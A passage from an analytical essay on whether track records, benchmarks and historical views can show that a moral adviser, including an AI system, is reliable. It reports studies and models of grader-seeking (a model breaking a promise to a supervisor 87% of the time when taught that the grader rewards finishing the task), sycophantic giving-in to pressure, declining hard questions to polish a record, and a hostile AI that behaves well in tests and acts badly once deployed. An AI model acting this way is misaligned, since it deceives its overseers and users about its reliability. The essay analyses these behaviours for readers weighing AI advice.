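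The result does not hold in every model. Huang discusses a similar one by Bruner and Holman in which the community does well. The agents in that model learn slowly whom to trust, see only the results of the colleagues they consulted, and can also learn how many colleagues to consult.

Huang's agents all toss coins, so none of them is a complete novice like the woman with the promise. The model would fit AI developers better if they trained new systems on the outputs of whichever system led an early ranking. The new systems would inherit the leader's mistakes, so later rankings would barely distinguish them from the leader.

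### How many correct answers are enough

For an adviser that has made no mistakes at all, a short calculation shows how much the length of the record matters. If the adviser errs at a rate p and the cases are independent, the chance of n correct answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance at 5% gives the highest error rate that the record leaves reasonably open:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

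The 3 in the rule of three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 independent cases without an error, the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate is about 3/300, or 1%. An adviser with an error rate of 1% or more would produce such a record at most about 5% of the time. This doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that this adviser's error rate is below 1%, because that chance also depends on how likely good advisers were to begin with.

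If an AI system gets all 50 of the cases a user is sure about right, its error rate on similar cases could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out an error rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 cases without a mistake. One mistake in 300 cases raises the upper bound on the error rate from 1% to about 1.6%.

The cases must also be independent. Suppose a test of 300 questions consists of 30 dilemmas, each worded in ten ways, and the system gives the same verdict on every wording of a dilemma. The test then has only 30 independent cases, and even with a perfect score, the system's error rate could still be as high as about 10%.

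A developer can also get a clean record by testing enough versions of a system. If it tests 20 versions, each with a true error rate of 1%, and their errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one version gets through 300 cases without a mistake. A customer who sees only that version's record would wrongly conclude that its error rate is probably below 1%. The version benefits from luck, as the lucky agents do in Huang's early rounds.

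### When the record covers the wrong questions

The 3/n bound applies only to future cases drawn from the same mix as the past ones. Suppose a system is always right about ordinary moral questions and wrong about half of the hard ones, and hard questions make up one in every 200 test cases. Its error rate on the test is 0.25%, so it has a 47% chance of answering 300 questions without a mistake. But people rarely ask for advice on ordinary questions, such as whether they may steal from a friend. Someone who asks the system only hard questions will get a wrong answer half the time, even though 300 correct answers seemed to limit its error rate to 1%.

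Even a small change in the mix of questions can matter. If a fraction f of future questions are of a kind the record never covered, the record puts no limit on errors on those questions, so it can only guarantee an overall error rate below 0.01 × (1 − f) + f. When f is one in ten, the bound rises from 1% to 10.9%. A new version of the model raises the same problem, because the record is of the old version's answers. How much of the record carries over depends on how similar the two versions are, which can't be determined from the record.

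Advisers may also influence which questions their records include. Huang leaves this out of the simulation but points out that a top scientist who works only on extremely difficult problems may have a worse record than a less able colleague. Experts may also prefer to share their controversial beliefs because the public is less interested in established ones.

An AI system could make its record look better by answering only easy questions. Suppose it receives 1,000 moral questions, 300 of them easy. It answers those 300 correctly, and it tells the people who asked the other 700 that thoughtful people disagree and the choice is theirs. If it had answered those 700, it would have gotten half of them wrong. Its record is 300 correct answers out of 300, although its error rate on all 1,000 questions would have been 35%.

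Such a record is fine as long as the system keeps declining the questions it would get wrong. But if a user won't accept "the choice is yours" and presses for a verdict, as the woman might well do, she is relying on the kind of answer that the record leaves out. A useful record would therefore include how often the system declined and how well it did when testers made it answer.

### An adviser that waits for its chance

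The models so far assume that the adviser doesn't react to being scored. Economists have studied advisers that do, using models of "cheap talk", in which sending a message doesn't itself affect the sender's payoff and the listener can't directly verify the message.

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel 1985) models a person deciding whether to trust an adviser whose motives are uncertain. As Morris (2001) explains in *Political Correctness*, Sobel assumed that a good adviser always tells the truth, while a bad one always wants the listener to choose wrongly. Even the bad adviser has a reason to give accurate advice, because a lie achieves nothing unless the listener believes it. It can build credibility by telling the truth and later "cash in", in Sobel's phrase, by lying. If nine minor decisions are followed by one that matters 20 times as much, a bad adviser that expects to lose all trust after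 one lie will tell the truth nine times and lie on the tenth.

A related example in Salonen and Wiberg's *Reputation Pays* (1987), based on a model by Kreps and Wilson, shows how little a clean record may prove. A board appoints a union chair for each of five terms. A safe candidate is worth 0.5 to the board per term. A more capable one is worth 1 if she carries out the board's policy and 0 if she carries out her own. The board puts the chance that she shares its aims at one in three, so it would choose the safe candidate if there were only one term.

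With five terms, the board appoints the capable candidate. If she secretly disagrees with the board, she still follows its policy for the first three terms, because keeping the job is worth more to her than getting her way for one term. In the fourth term she is equally likely to follow the board's policy or her own, and in the fifth, if she still has the job, she follows her own. After three perfect terms, the board's confidence that she shares its aims is still one in three, because both kinds of candidate would have behaved identically, making the likelihood ratio 1. If she also follows the board's policy in the fourth term, its confidence rises to one in two, just before the term in which a disloyal chair would certainly follow her own policy.

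The board got three good terms out of her, so appointing her was not a mistake, but it would be wrong to treat those terms as evidence about the last one. Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti (2022), in *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty*, find a similar pattern in a model where an institution, such as a health agency, always wants the public to take the same action. When its reputation is very high, a strategic institution lies whenever the truth would not lead to that action, and the public still believes it. They mention Volkswagen's emissions scandal as a possible real case of a firm relaxing its standards at a peak of popularity.

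In *Using Privileged Information To Manipulate Markets*, Benabou and Laroque extended Sobel's model to advisers whose own information is imperfect, and found that a dishonest adviser can mislead people repeatedly without ever being fully found out. Recognizing a lie would end the deception, but listeners can't be sure that a wrong answer was a lie, because honest advisers make mistakes too. Dishonest moral advice can often escape detection in the same way, because a bad answer to a hard question looks like an honest error.

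A cautious person might start an untested adviser on small matters and raise the stakes gradually. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) shows why this can work, although in its model the person receiving the advice, not the adviser, may be secretly biased. When the possible conflict of interest is large, rising stakes give the biased party a reason to behave well early on, because it has more to lose later. But in the final period, when the stakes are highest, it follows its bias anyway.

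### An honest adviser with a reputation to protect

Morris asks what an adviser does if she wants exactly what the listener wants but the listener isn't sure that she does. In his example, a social scientist who is not racist has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. A racist would also recommend against it, so if she gives her honest opinion, the policy maker will take her later advice less seriously, even though she expects that advice to be useful.

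Suppose the policy maker thinks she is equally likely to be well-meaning or biased. A well-meaning adviser reports her honest conclusion, which is correct 75% of the time, and a biased one always recommends against the policy. In Morris's model the truth comes out after each decision. If she recommends against the policy and turns out to be right, the probability that she is well-meaning becomes:

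(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 43%

Her reputation fell from 50% even though she was right, and it would have fallen to 20% if she had been wrong. Recommending the policy would have raised it to 100% whether or not she was right, because a biased adviser never recommends it.

She therefore has a reason to recommend the policy against her own judgment, and this reason grows stronger the more she cares about later decisions. The policy maker understands this, so he learns less from her support than he would if she were certain to be candid. Morris proves that if the later decision matters enough, he learns nothing from her advice on the current one. This can happen even if she is not vain or worried about her career and only wants people to listen to her on the later decision.

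In Morris's model, keeping a record of the adviser can still make biased advisers behave better and help the listener identify them. Whether these benefits outweigh the lost candor depends on the model's parameters. When the current decision matters more than the later one, an unbiased adviser can tell the truth despite the risk to its reputation, so candor is lost mainly on minor questions. On those questions, a biased adviser may be telling the truth to gain trust while an unbiased one is shading it to keep trust. This is a problem for anyone who relies on track records, because most of a typical record consists of minor questions.

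The woman's system might be in the social scientist's position. If people suspect chatbots of excusing whatever their users find convenient, a system that tells her to break her promise will look like one of those chatbots, even if its advice is right. A system that gave weight to its reputation would therefore tell her to keep the promise.

### Which assumptions fit an AI system

The bad adviser in Sobel's model must have lasting aims opposed to the listener's and be able to tell when a lie would benefit it. An AI system may have no such aims, but a spotless record on small questions is poor evidence of that, since a hostile adviser in the model could have the same record. The assumption of lasting, opposed aims fits some developers more obviously. A company has lasting interests, and it could give sound advice for years before biasing its answers on a matter where it has a lot of money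 at stake.

The adviser in Morris's model cares whether people will listen to her in the future. A chatbot usually begins each conversation with no memory of earlier ones, so it may have no reputation to think about. Training can still have the same effect as concern for reputation, and there is evidence that it teaches models to please their graders. If graders mark down answers that sound like those of a biased adviser, training will make those answers rarer, including the correct ones.

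Morris also assumes that the listener suspects a bias in one known direction. This fits AI systems less well, because users suspect them of being too permissive or too preachy, and of leaning left or right. He also considers an adviser who might be biased either way. With only two possible messages, she can safely tell the truth, but with a wider range, her advice tends to cluster in the middle. An AI system has an unlimited range of messages, so under this version of the model we would expect it to say often that both sides have a point.

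Morris also assumes that nobody can reward the adviser for being accurate or check what she knew. Developers can do both for mathematics and programming, but not for most evaluative questions. We should therefore be slow to assume that a system that is frank about a faulty proof will be equally frank about a broken promise.

A developer can copy an AI system and test it on thousands of high-stakes decisions before anyone acts on its advice, which isn't possible with the advisers in these models. The union board had to live through four terms to find out how its chair would behave in the fifth. A hostile AI system can't wait for a safe moment to give harmful advice unless it can tell these tests from real decisions. If it can, it can behave well throughout the tests, as a hostile chair would in the early terms.

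## Benchmark evidence from checkable tasks and from human moral verdicts

Researchers test AI systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Most benchmarks cover checkable tasks such as programming and mathematics, and the best systems score very highly on many of them. Fewer benchmarks ask moral questions and compare the systems' answers with people's. A layperson can look at either kind of score before taking a system's advice, but neither is easy to interpret.

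### Model size and agreement with the public

If ability on checkable tasks carried over to moral judgment, more capable models should give better moral answers. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, looked for a similar pattern across 75 model configurations with 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is a rough guide to its general ability.

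The moral questions came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Takemoto generated 10,000 such dilemmas, varying nine factors that included the victims' ages, their number, their social status and whether they were crossing legally. For each model, Takemoto estimated how strongly each factor shifted its choices, and then measured how far these nine numbers lay from the nine for the human participants. Larger models were closer to the human answers:

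distance ∝ (number of parameters)^(−0.10)

A model with ten times as many parameters is about 21% closer to the human answers, so halving the distance takes roughly a thousandfold increase in size. Size accounts for about half of the variation between models (R² = 0.50). Models that reason at length before answering were also closer than other models of the same size, especially among the smaller ones.

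General ability and agreement with the public rise together, though slowly. Takemoto describes this as more reliable moral judgment, which goes too far. On average, participants in the Moral Machine preferred to spare people of high social status over people of low status, and fit people over large ones. A model that gave no weight to status would score worse on that factor, though many people would think it the better judge. The largest models also had similar scores, so the measure would hardly help someone choose between two of today's leading systems.

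### Judging research proposals

Some non-moral questions also lack a reliable answer key. Experts often have to judge things that nobody can verify at the time, such as which of two research projects is more worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models could make this sort of judgment about AI safety research, which studies how to prevent AI systems from causing harm.

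Ten safety researchers each scored 135 proposals that a model had written, working alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. A model gets the pair right if it picks the proposal that this researcher preferred. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and other researchers would be right an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 60%, and the rest ranged down to about 41%.

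Most of the models did no better than chance. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so the test can't reliably rank the models against one another. But even Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best available models at other kinds of work, did not score clearly above chance.

AI systems have done much better at safety research when the results were measurable. Anthropic had AI systems look for ways to reduce ten known failures in smaller models, using benchmarks to show which methods worked. The systems' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The two studies are only loosely comparable because they used different tasks, but they suggest that a system can outdo experts when it has a score to improve and still choose poorly between proposals.

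The 77% figure probably overstates how well the humans did. Before discussion and filtering, Baig and colleagues found that researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, which is hardly better than the models did. The benchmark keeps the pairs on which people found it easiest to agree. The researchers also had only 90 minutes to score 15 proposals, or six minutes each. A reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. Nobody carried out the proposed projects, so the benchmark can't show whether the proposals researchers liked would have worked.

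Some of the models' mistakes were systematic. Each proposal responded to a question about safety research, and models tended to favor whichever proposal answered its question more directly, although they were instructed not to focus on this. Fable 5 got 69% right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score was 60%, so it must have gotten only about a quarter of the other 18 right, which is worse than guessing. A bias this regular may be fairly easy to train away, and Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap.

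TASTE tests hard-to-verify judgment rather than moral judgment, and a system could be bad at one and good at the other. It is still relevant to the likelihood ratio for a record on checkable tasks. Nobody can count how many unreliable moral advisers have excellent records on such tasks, but many models with these records performed at about chance level on TASTE. This is a reason to think the likelihood ratio for moral advice is closer to 1 than a developer might suppose.

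Some users report the same pattern informally. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but is very poor at working out what its user wants. He adds that it seems very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly.

### Models that learn to please the grader

That last complaint points to a more general problem with high scores. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader, usually automated, scores a model's answers and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. A model trained this way may learn to do what its developers intended, or whatever it expects the grader to reward. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended.

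Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They made two copies of a version of OpenAI's o3 from late in a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy on invented documents which stated that the grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. The other copy's documents stated the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task in which the model had to either keep an explicit promise to a supervisor or break it to finish the job.

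One copy was taught that the grader rewards finishing, and it broke its promise 87% of the time. The other was taught that the grader rewards honesty, and it broke its promise 9% of the time. When Højmark and colleagues repeated this with a version from earlier in the same training run, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

If someone tested the late version with a moral benchmark that rewards keeping promises, it would probably do very well, and so would a model that kept its promises no matter who was grading. If 95% of each kind would pass, passing has a likelihood ratio of 1. Højmark and colleagues make the same point about tests of whether models behave as their developers intend. They also quote models that recognized an experiment as a test and picked the answer they expected the graders to reward.

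These were unfinished models, and the safety training that developers add before release may weaken the habit. Højmark and colleagues doubt that the standard methods will be enough, because a model that predicts its grader well also scores well during safety training. A layperson sees the score but can't check what produced it, because that would take two copies of the model and many false documents.

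### Reference verdicts as an answer key

Current AI systems' closest thing to a moral track record is how their moral answers score against human judgments of the same cases. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers that evaluated the moral abilities of language models. In 52 of them, researchers scored the models against a reference standard, which might come from paid online workers or experts. Researchers asked in only 10 papers whether a verdict fell within the range that reasonable people could accept.

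Snoswell and colleagues think a true answer key is unattainable for most hard moral questions. Reasonable people disagree about them, and there is no good way to choose among the several methods of combining their verdicts. The combined verdicts can also contradict one another. Suppose three people consider the woman's promise to her father. All three think she must keep it if, and only if, it still binds her and keeping it wrongs nobody.

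| | Does the promise still bind her? | Would keeping it wrong nobody? | Must she keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second person | Yes | No | No |
| Third person | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The three majority verdicts are inconsistent with each other, even though each person's own verdicts are consistent. A consistent adviser can match at most two of the three, so only an adviser that contradicts itself can get a perfect score.

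Snoswell and colleagues would rather test whether a model is reasonable than whether it is right. A reasonable model gives verdicts within an acceptable range, supports them with adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike, and makes only understandable mistakes. This standard is lower, but testers can apply much of it without an answer key.

### Ask Delphi

The best-known attempt to build a moral adviser from reference verdicts is Ask Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021. Anyone could type in an action or a question and get back a short verdict such as "it's wrong" or "it's okay". In *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), Liwei Jiang and colleagues reported training it on about 1.7 million human moral judgments from earlier datasets, which drew many of their situations from online forums and advice columns. Crowd workers then checked its answers to new cases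 and accepted 92.1% of them. GPT-3, a leading general-purpose language model at the time, scored 52.3% without special training.

Within days, the public had found answers that hardly anyone would accept. Delphi rated committing genocide as acceptable if it made everybody happy. In a test reported by *The New York Times*, the psychologist Joseph Austerweil asked whether to kill one person to save others. Delphi's answer was no for saving one person, yes for saving 100, and no again for saving 101. The researchers updated the system and stressed that it was an experiment, not a source of advice.

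Delphi's 92.1% was a valid result for cases like those in the test. The natural assumption that it would also reject genocide rests on our experience of people, since a person who judged that many ordinary cases correctly would almost certainly do so. Members of the public also chose their questions differently from the researchers. Many were trying to catch the system out, and they could add a phrase like "if it makes everybody happy" to a question.

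Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, explain the underlying problem with an analogy to mathematics. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to mathematical questions would reproduce their errors, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller. It would score 100% when graded against those answers without being good at mathematics. They also cite 2022 work in which language models outperformed humans on an ethics dataset but made moral mistakes that people rarely make.

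### Matching people's verdicts for different reasons

In February 2026, Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an article in *Nature* about how to evaluate the moral competence of language models. They take moral competence to mean reaching appropriate verdicts because of the considerations that make them appropriate. The most basic challenge, which they call the facsimile problem, is that a model may reproduce the way people talk about morality without the competence that normally lies behind such talk. A benchmark that records only verdicts can't show whether a model has that competence.

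Their second challenge is that moral decisions depend on many considerations at once, and a small change in circumstances can alter which matters most. A model's success on one version of a case is therefore weak evidence that it will succeed on the next. The third is that moral views differ across cultures and professions, while developers offer one model to everyone, so it's unclear whose verdicts should set the standard.

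A tester can check whether a system is only imitating moral judgment by using cases that resemble a familiar wrong without being one. For instance, a woman opens her father's private letters every morning and reads them aloud to him, at his request, because he has lost his sight. Few people would call this an invasion of privacy. A system that did would probably be reacting to the case's superficial resemblance to one.

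A more direct approach is to ask for reasons as well as verdicts. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) gave human annotators and several models 500 short cases from ETHICS, a widely used benchmark of moral judgments. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the human majority on 88% to 89% of the cases. This is an excellent record by the usual standard, and about as often as the annotators agreed with one another.

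For many of the cases, people and models also chose reasons from the same list, and their choices differed. In one case, someone says they don't have to pay at a toll booth because they stole the car. All the annotators and models rejected the excuse. Most annotators marked it as irrelevant to whether the driver owes the toll, but every model marked it as morally wrong, apparently in response to the theft. Across all the cases about duties and excuses, the annotators' most common choice was "irrelevant", at 38%, while the three leading models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time.

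When annotators were asked to name the principle at stake in these cases, they chose promise-keeping most often. The models chose it much less often and put more weight on harm, respect and justice. This difference is relevant to the woman, who is asking about a promise. A system that gives promises too little weight might match most people's verdicts on everyday cases, where several reasons support the same verdict, but go wrong on a case like hers, where the reasons conflict.

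The evidence for this is only suggestive. The annotators chose different principles from one another. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical choices), their agreement with each other on these cases was 0.27, and their agreement with the models was only slightly lower, at 0.24. There were only five annotators, all from Central Europe. A model's stated reasons may also have had little to do with how it reached its verdict. Where people and models disagree, the people aren't always right. For example, the annotators unanimously accepted that a man who sells a customer a nice truck deserves to have the customer advertise him, and the leading models did not.

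The leading models agreed with one another on 91% of verdicts, more often than the annotators agreed with one another. This is consistent with the suspicion that asking several chatbots is little better than asking one.

### Verdicts that change with the wording

Moral verdicts should depend on what happened, not on how someone describes it. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested this with 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They used an AI model to rewrite each dilemma in 11 ways and collected about 129,000 verdicts on the rewritten versions from four other models. The models could blame the narrator, the other person, everyone or no one, or answer that there wasn't enough information.

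Trivial edits, such as changing the weather or removing one sentence, changed 7.5% of the verdicts. That is about the rate expected from chance, since rerunning the same text changed 4% to 13% of the models' verdicts. But when van Nuenen and Sachdeva shifted the point of view, retelling a dilemma in the third person or in the first person without the forum's distinctive language, 24.3% of the verdicts changed. Two reviewers read 100 of the rewritten dilemmas and found that every one preserved the original conflict.

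Adding a single sentence also shifted the verdicts in predictable directions. Narrators got more of the blame if they mentioned that most people thought they had overreacted, and often if they insisted that they had done nothing wrong.

The format of the question mattered most. Models' structured verdicts matched only 67.6% of the time when van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed the instructions, for example by asking for the explanation before the verdict. When they included free-form advice, which is what chatbot users normally get, only 35.7% of the verdicts were the same in all three formats. Part of that drop may come from the difficulty of sorting free-form advice into five categories, since two human annotators agreed on the category only 66% of the time. Still, a benchmark score from one format may be a poor guide to the advice that people receive in another.

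Changed verdicts are useful evidence because nobody needs an answer key to interpret them. If two versions of a case have the same correct verdict and a model gives two different ones, at least one must be wrong. When this happens in a fraction f of cases, the model's error rate over both versions is therefore:

error rate ≥ f/2

Changing the point of view changed 24.3% of the verdicts, so at least 12% of the verdicts were wrong if each case has only one correct verdict. That assumption is doubtful for some cases. The verdicts changed most often in ambiguous cases, where "no one is at fault" and "the other person is at fault" might both be reasonable.

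There is no corresponding upper limit on the error rate. A model that gave the wrong verdict on both versions of every case would never change its verdict between versions, so f would be 0 while its error rate was 100%.

### Verdicts that change under pressure

People also tell chatbots what answer they expect. A good adviser should give way when the other person is right and hold firm when they are wrong, so a test needs to cover both cases. Kim and Flanigan (2026) tested both in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*. They gave nine models factual and moral questions with two options each, and added a note claiming, without giving reasons, that experts or a large majority favored one option. In some trials that option was the benchmark's answer, and in others it was the alternative.

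On factual questions, strongly worded notes led the models to correct 40% of their wrong answers and to abandon 32% of their right ones. On moral questions, both figures were 37%. Kim and Flanigan divide the rate of good changes by the rate of bad ones for each model, and this ratio averages 1.58 for facts and 1.04 for morality. They conclude that models can distinguish pressure toward a right answer from pressure toward a wrong one when the question is factual but not when it is moral.

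A serious problem with this conclusion is that the models answered only 50.3% of the moral questions correctly before anyone applied pressure, which is what guessing would produce. If a model's first answers are unrelated to the answer key, the key sorts them into "right" and "wrong" at random, and we would expect pressure to change right answers as often as wrong ones. The low score is also odd because the moral questions came from ETHICS, and Machidon and colleagues found that newer models matched people on nearly nine in ten of the ETHICS cases they selected. Some of the difference must be due to the models and the selection of cases, but Kim and Flanigan may also have made the questions confusing when they converted them to a two-option format.

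The finding that still holds is how often a bare assertion changed a model's moral answer. GPT-4o gave up 13% of its correct answers under pressure, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini gave up 68%. Most of the models gave in more often when asked to reason briefly before answering, and GPT-4o's figure rose to 34%. In a sample of moral cases where a model gave in, its written reasoning usually treated the majority's view as a moral argument. So when a user hints at the answer she wants and the model gives it with a well-reasoned explanation, the model may only be repeating her opinion.

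The models changed their answers to agree with these invented authorities without being able to check. Deferring to experts isn't always a mistake, since a novice who is told that the leading authorities all favor one answer has some reason to accept it.

### Noticing what matters

Most tests give the model a short case with the irrelevant details already removed. In Snoswell and colleagues' view, removing them is 99% of the work, so these tests grade the model only on the last 1%. People who need advice often don't know which details matter, and they may mention the most important one in passing.

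Kilov and colleagues collected responses from six models and from ordinary people to 12 published moral cases. For each case, respondents listed the morally relevant features, weighted them, gave reasons, reached a conclusion and listed what further information was needed. About 590 members of the public then compared the responses in pairs, without being told that any came from an AI system. None of the models did worse than the ordinary people on any of these tasks, and four did better at identifying the relevant features.

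Kilov and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 12 new cases that no model could have seen in training. They removed morally loaded language and left the relevant features among irrelevant details. On the published cases, the models' lists of relevant features had been as good as people's or better. On the new cases, none of the models did better than people, and three did worse. The weakest was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Kilov and colleagues estimate that an assessor would prefer its list to an ordinary person's about 41% of the time.

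These differences are modest, and the human responses had an advantage because Kilov and colleagues used the best of several for each case. The assessors were laypeople, so the experiment shows which answers laypeople find better. They didn't prefer the responses of professional moral philosophers to those of ordinary people. Perhaps the philosophers' responses were no better, or perhaps the assessors couldn't tell that they were. The same doubt applies to studies in which the public rates AI moral advice highly.

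The models in these last three studies are old by the standards of late 2026, and current ones may well be more consistent and observant, so the figures are a poor guide to any system now on sale. The methods are more useful because anyone can apply them to a new system.

### A test that a layperson can run

All of these tests are better at showing that an adviser is unreliable than at showing that it is reliable. If a system reverses its verdict when a story moves from the first person to the third, it has made a mistake, whichever verdict is correct. If its verdict stays the same, it may be right or consistently mistaken. High agreement with people is also ambiguous, because Delphi had it, and so would a model that had only learned what graders like.

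A layperson can take advantage of this without an answer key or any technical skill. The woman could start by asking her question several times in identical words, each time in a new conversation with the system's memory turned off. If the verdict varies, she should treat it as close to a guess. If it is steady, she can start changing the description:

- She tells the story in the third person, as something that happened to a neighbor, and then again as her son or her father might tell it.
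- She adds that everyone in the family thinks she should keep the promise, and in another conversation that everyone thinks she should break it.
- She writes two rambling pages about her father's illness, the house and the weather, mentions once that her son sits up with him most nights, and sees whether the system picks this out.
- She asks for a one-word verdict in one conversation and for open-ended advice in another.

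None of these changes should alter the answer, although a fact that only her father or her son would know might reasonably change it. She also needs to try changes that should alter the answer, because a system that always recommends keeping promises would pass every test so far. She could say that her father released her from the promise before he became ill, or that she has no son and a nurse comes every night. If the verdict stays the same, the system isn't taking the relevant facts into account.

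A few trials can reveal a lot if they go badly. Suppose a user asks a system ten moral questions in two wordings each, and its verdict changes on four of them. If each question has one correct verdict, at least four of the 20 answers (20%) are wrong. If no verdict changed, the user would learn less. At 95% confidence, the verdict might still change on as many as 26% of similar questions, and the test would put no upper limit on how often the system gives the same wrong verdict to both wordings.

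## Historical evidence: agreement with later moral opinion

A benchmark built on reference verdicts scores a system against what people think now, so a system that rejected a mistake nearly everyone makes would lose marks for it. With past thinkers, we can instead compare their views with later moral opinion. Some held views that their neighbors thought absurd but that most people now accept. If one thinker did this repeatedly, we might have reason to trust that thinker, or the thinker's method, on questions that are still open.

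### Being right early

The usual example is Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832), the English philosopher who founded utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever produces the greatest balance of happiness over suffering. Bentham called for the abolition of slavery, equal rights for women, the right to divorce and an end to the death penalty. He also thought the law should stop punishing sex between men. Holden Karnofsky cites this record in *Future-proof ethics* (2022), where he looks for a way to make moral decisions that will still look good after a great deal of moral progress.

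Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, starts from the poor record of common sense. People in the past mostly judged right and wrong by intuitions they had absorbed from those around them, which led many of them to approve of slavery and of hanging men for homosexuality. Anyone who relies on the same method today should expect to make similar errors. Karnofsky suggests deriving moral views from a few principles instead, because a person can check a few principles closely for bias but can't do the same for thousands of separate reactions. He favors weighing all benefits and harms on one consistent scale and counting every being that can feel pleasure or suffer. Bentham held roughly these principles, and Karnofsky takes Bentham's record as a suggestive sign that they help people get "ahead of the curve".

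Vacchablogga's *The argument from predictive success* (2019), a post on a philosophy blog, explains why it matters that a moral view came before most people accepted it. Suppose a philosopher in 2019 notices that her theory would deny women the vote. She will change the theory, so its agreement with women's suffrage may show only that she copied the right answer from others. A philosopher in 1789 whose theory supported women's suffrage would have been tempted to drop that support. If he kept it, copying can't explain why he was right. The post quotes the philosopher William MacAskill, who compares such early moral claims to the bold predictions by which we judge a scientific theory.

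The likelihood ratio for a correct moral view therefore depends on when it was expressed. Good and bad advisers now both say that slavery is wrong, so hearing one say it is almost no evidence that the adviser is good. It would have been much stronger evidence in a slave-trading port in 1700.

Bentham used this method in *Offences Against One's Self*, which he wrote about 1785 and Louis Crompton first published in 1978. English law then punished sodomy by hanging. Bentham argues that the act causes neither partner pain, since both are willing, and gives nobody else anything to fear. He then takes up the harms that other writers had alleged. Montesquieu thought it weakened men, but Bentham replies that the Greeks and Romans practiced it widely and had a reputation for being stronger and braver than modern Europeans. Voltaire thought it would destroy the human race if everybody did it. Bentham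 answers that men have far more sexual energy than reproduction needs, and that if a threat to population justified burning men alive for sodomy, monks ought to be roasted over a slow fire.

Bentham seems to have reached this conclusion against his own feelings. He calls the acts "abominations" and writes that he had tormented himself for years looking for a sufficient reason to punish them so severely. He may have used this language to reassure his readers. But if he was sincere, his principle helped him reach the conclusion, because his feelings alone would have led him to a different one. He withheld the essay for fear of public outrage, so the public of his day could not have counted it for or against him.

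Bentham's views on animals are harder to score. In a passage published in 1789, he compared the legal position of animals with that of slaves and argued that what matters is whether a being can suffer, not whether it can reason or speak. Most people now accept that tormenting animals is wrong. In the same passage, he defended eating them, arguing that they don't dread death in advance and that people usually kill them more quickly than nature would. Most people still accept eating animals, but if opinion turns against meat in the next century, a scorer will have to change his defense of it from a hit to a miss.

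### Kant's record

Bentham's admirers often compare him with Immanuel Kant (1724–1804), who based ethics on duties that he thought reason imposes on everyone. In *Jerks, Zombie Robots, and Other Philosophical Misadventures*, Schwitzgebel (2018) lists some of the views Kant published in *The Metaphysics of Morals* in 1797. Kant held that other people must return a runaway wife or servant on demand, whatever drove her to leave, and that women and servants should not vote. He called homosexuality an unmentionable vice and considered masturbation in some ways worse than suicide. He thought that giving away a tooth for transplant into someone else's mouth was partly murdering oneself, and that even selling one's hair was not entirely blameless. He also wrote that a child born outside marriage has slipped into the commonwealth like contraband, so the commonwealth can ignore its killing.

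Schwitzgebel thinks that, with historical distance, we can see that Kant's arguments for these conclusions are bad. That should make us suspicious of Kant's more abstract arguments too, since a mistake there would not lead to a conclusion so plainly odious that we would notice it. This argument uses an adviser's poor record on questions where we think we can judge the answers as a reason to distrust the adviser on questions where we can't.

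The worst item on the list, Kant's remark about contraband, may not belong there. Most scholars think he wanted a lighter punishment for an unmarried mother who killed her baby and gave the remark as his reason. On another reading, he thought the law should protect the child like any other and was attributing the contraband argument to the Italian jurist Cesare Beccaria. A scorer would have to settle this dispute among Kant specialists before marking the answer.

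Kant also had successes. *Doubts about track record arguments for utilitarianism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) he attacked slavery and European colonialism and proposed an international federation rather like the United Nations. The early utilitarians also had failures. Bentham put much effort into the Panopticon, a prison whose guards could watch any inmate at any time. John Stuart Mill, the most famous utilitarian after Bentham, worked for the British East India Company for 35 years and defended "vigorous despotism" in the colonies.

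Vacchablogga complains that MacAskill compared Bentham's and Mill's best claims with Kant's worst. A fair comparison would need a representative sample of each man's bold claims. It isn't obvious what that would contain, because Kant's defenders would want to include what he wrote about human dignity, and his critics what he wrote about haircuts.

### Scoring a record fairly

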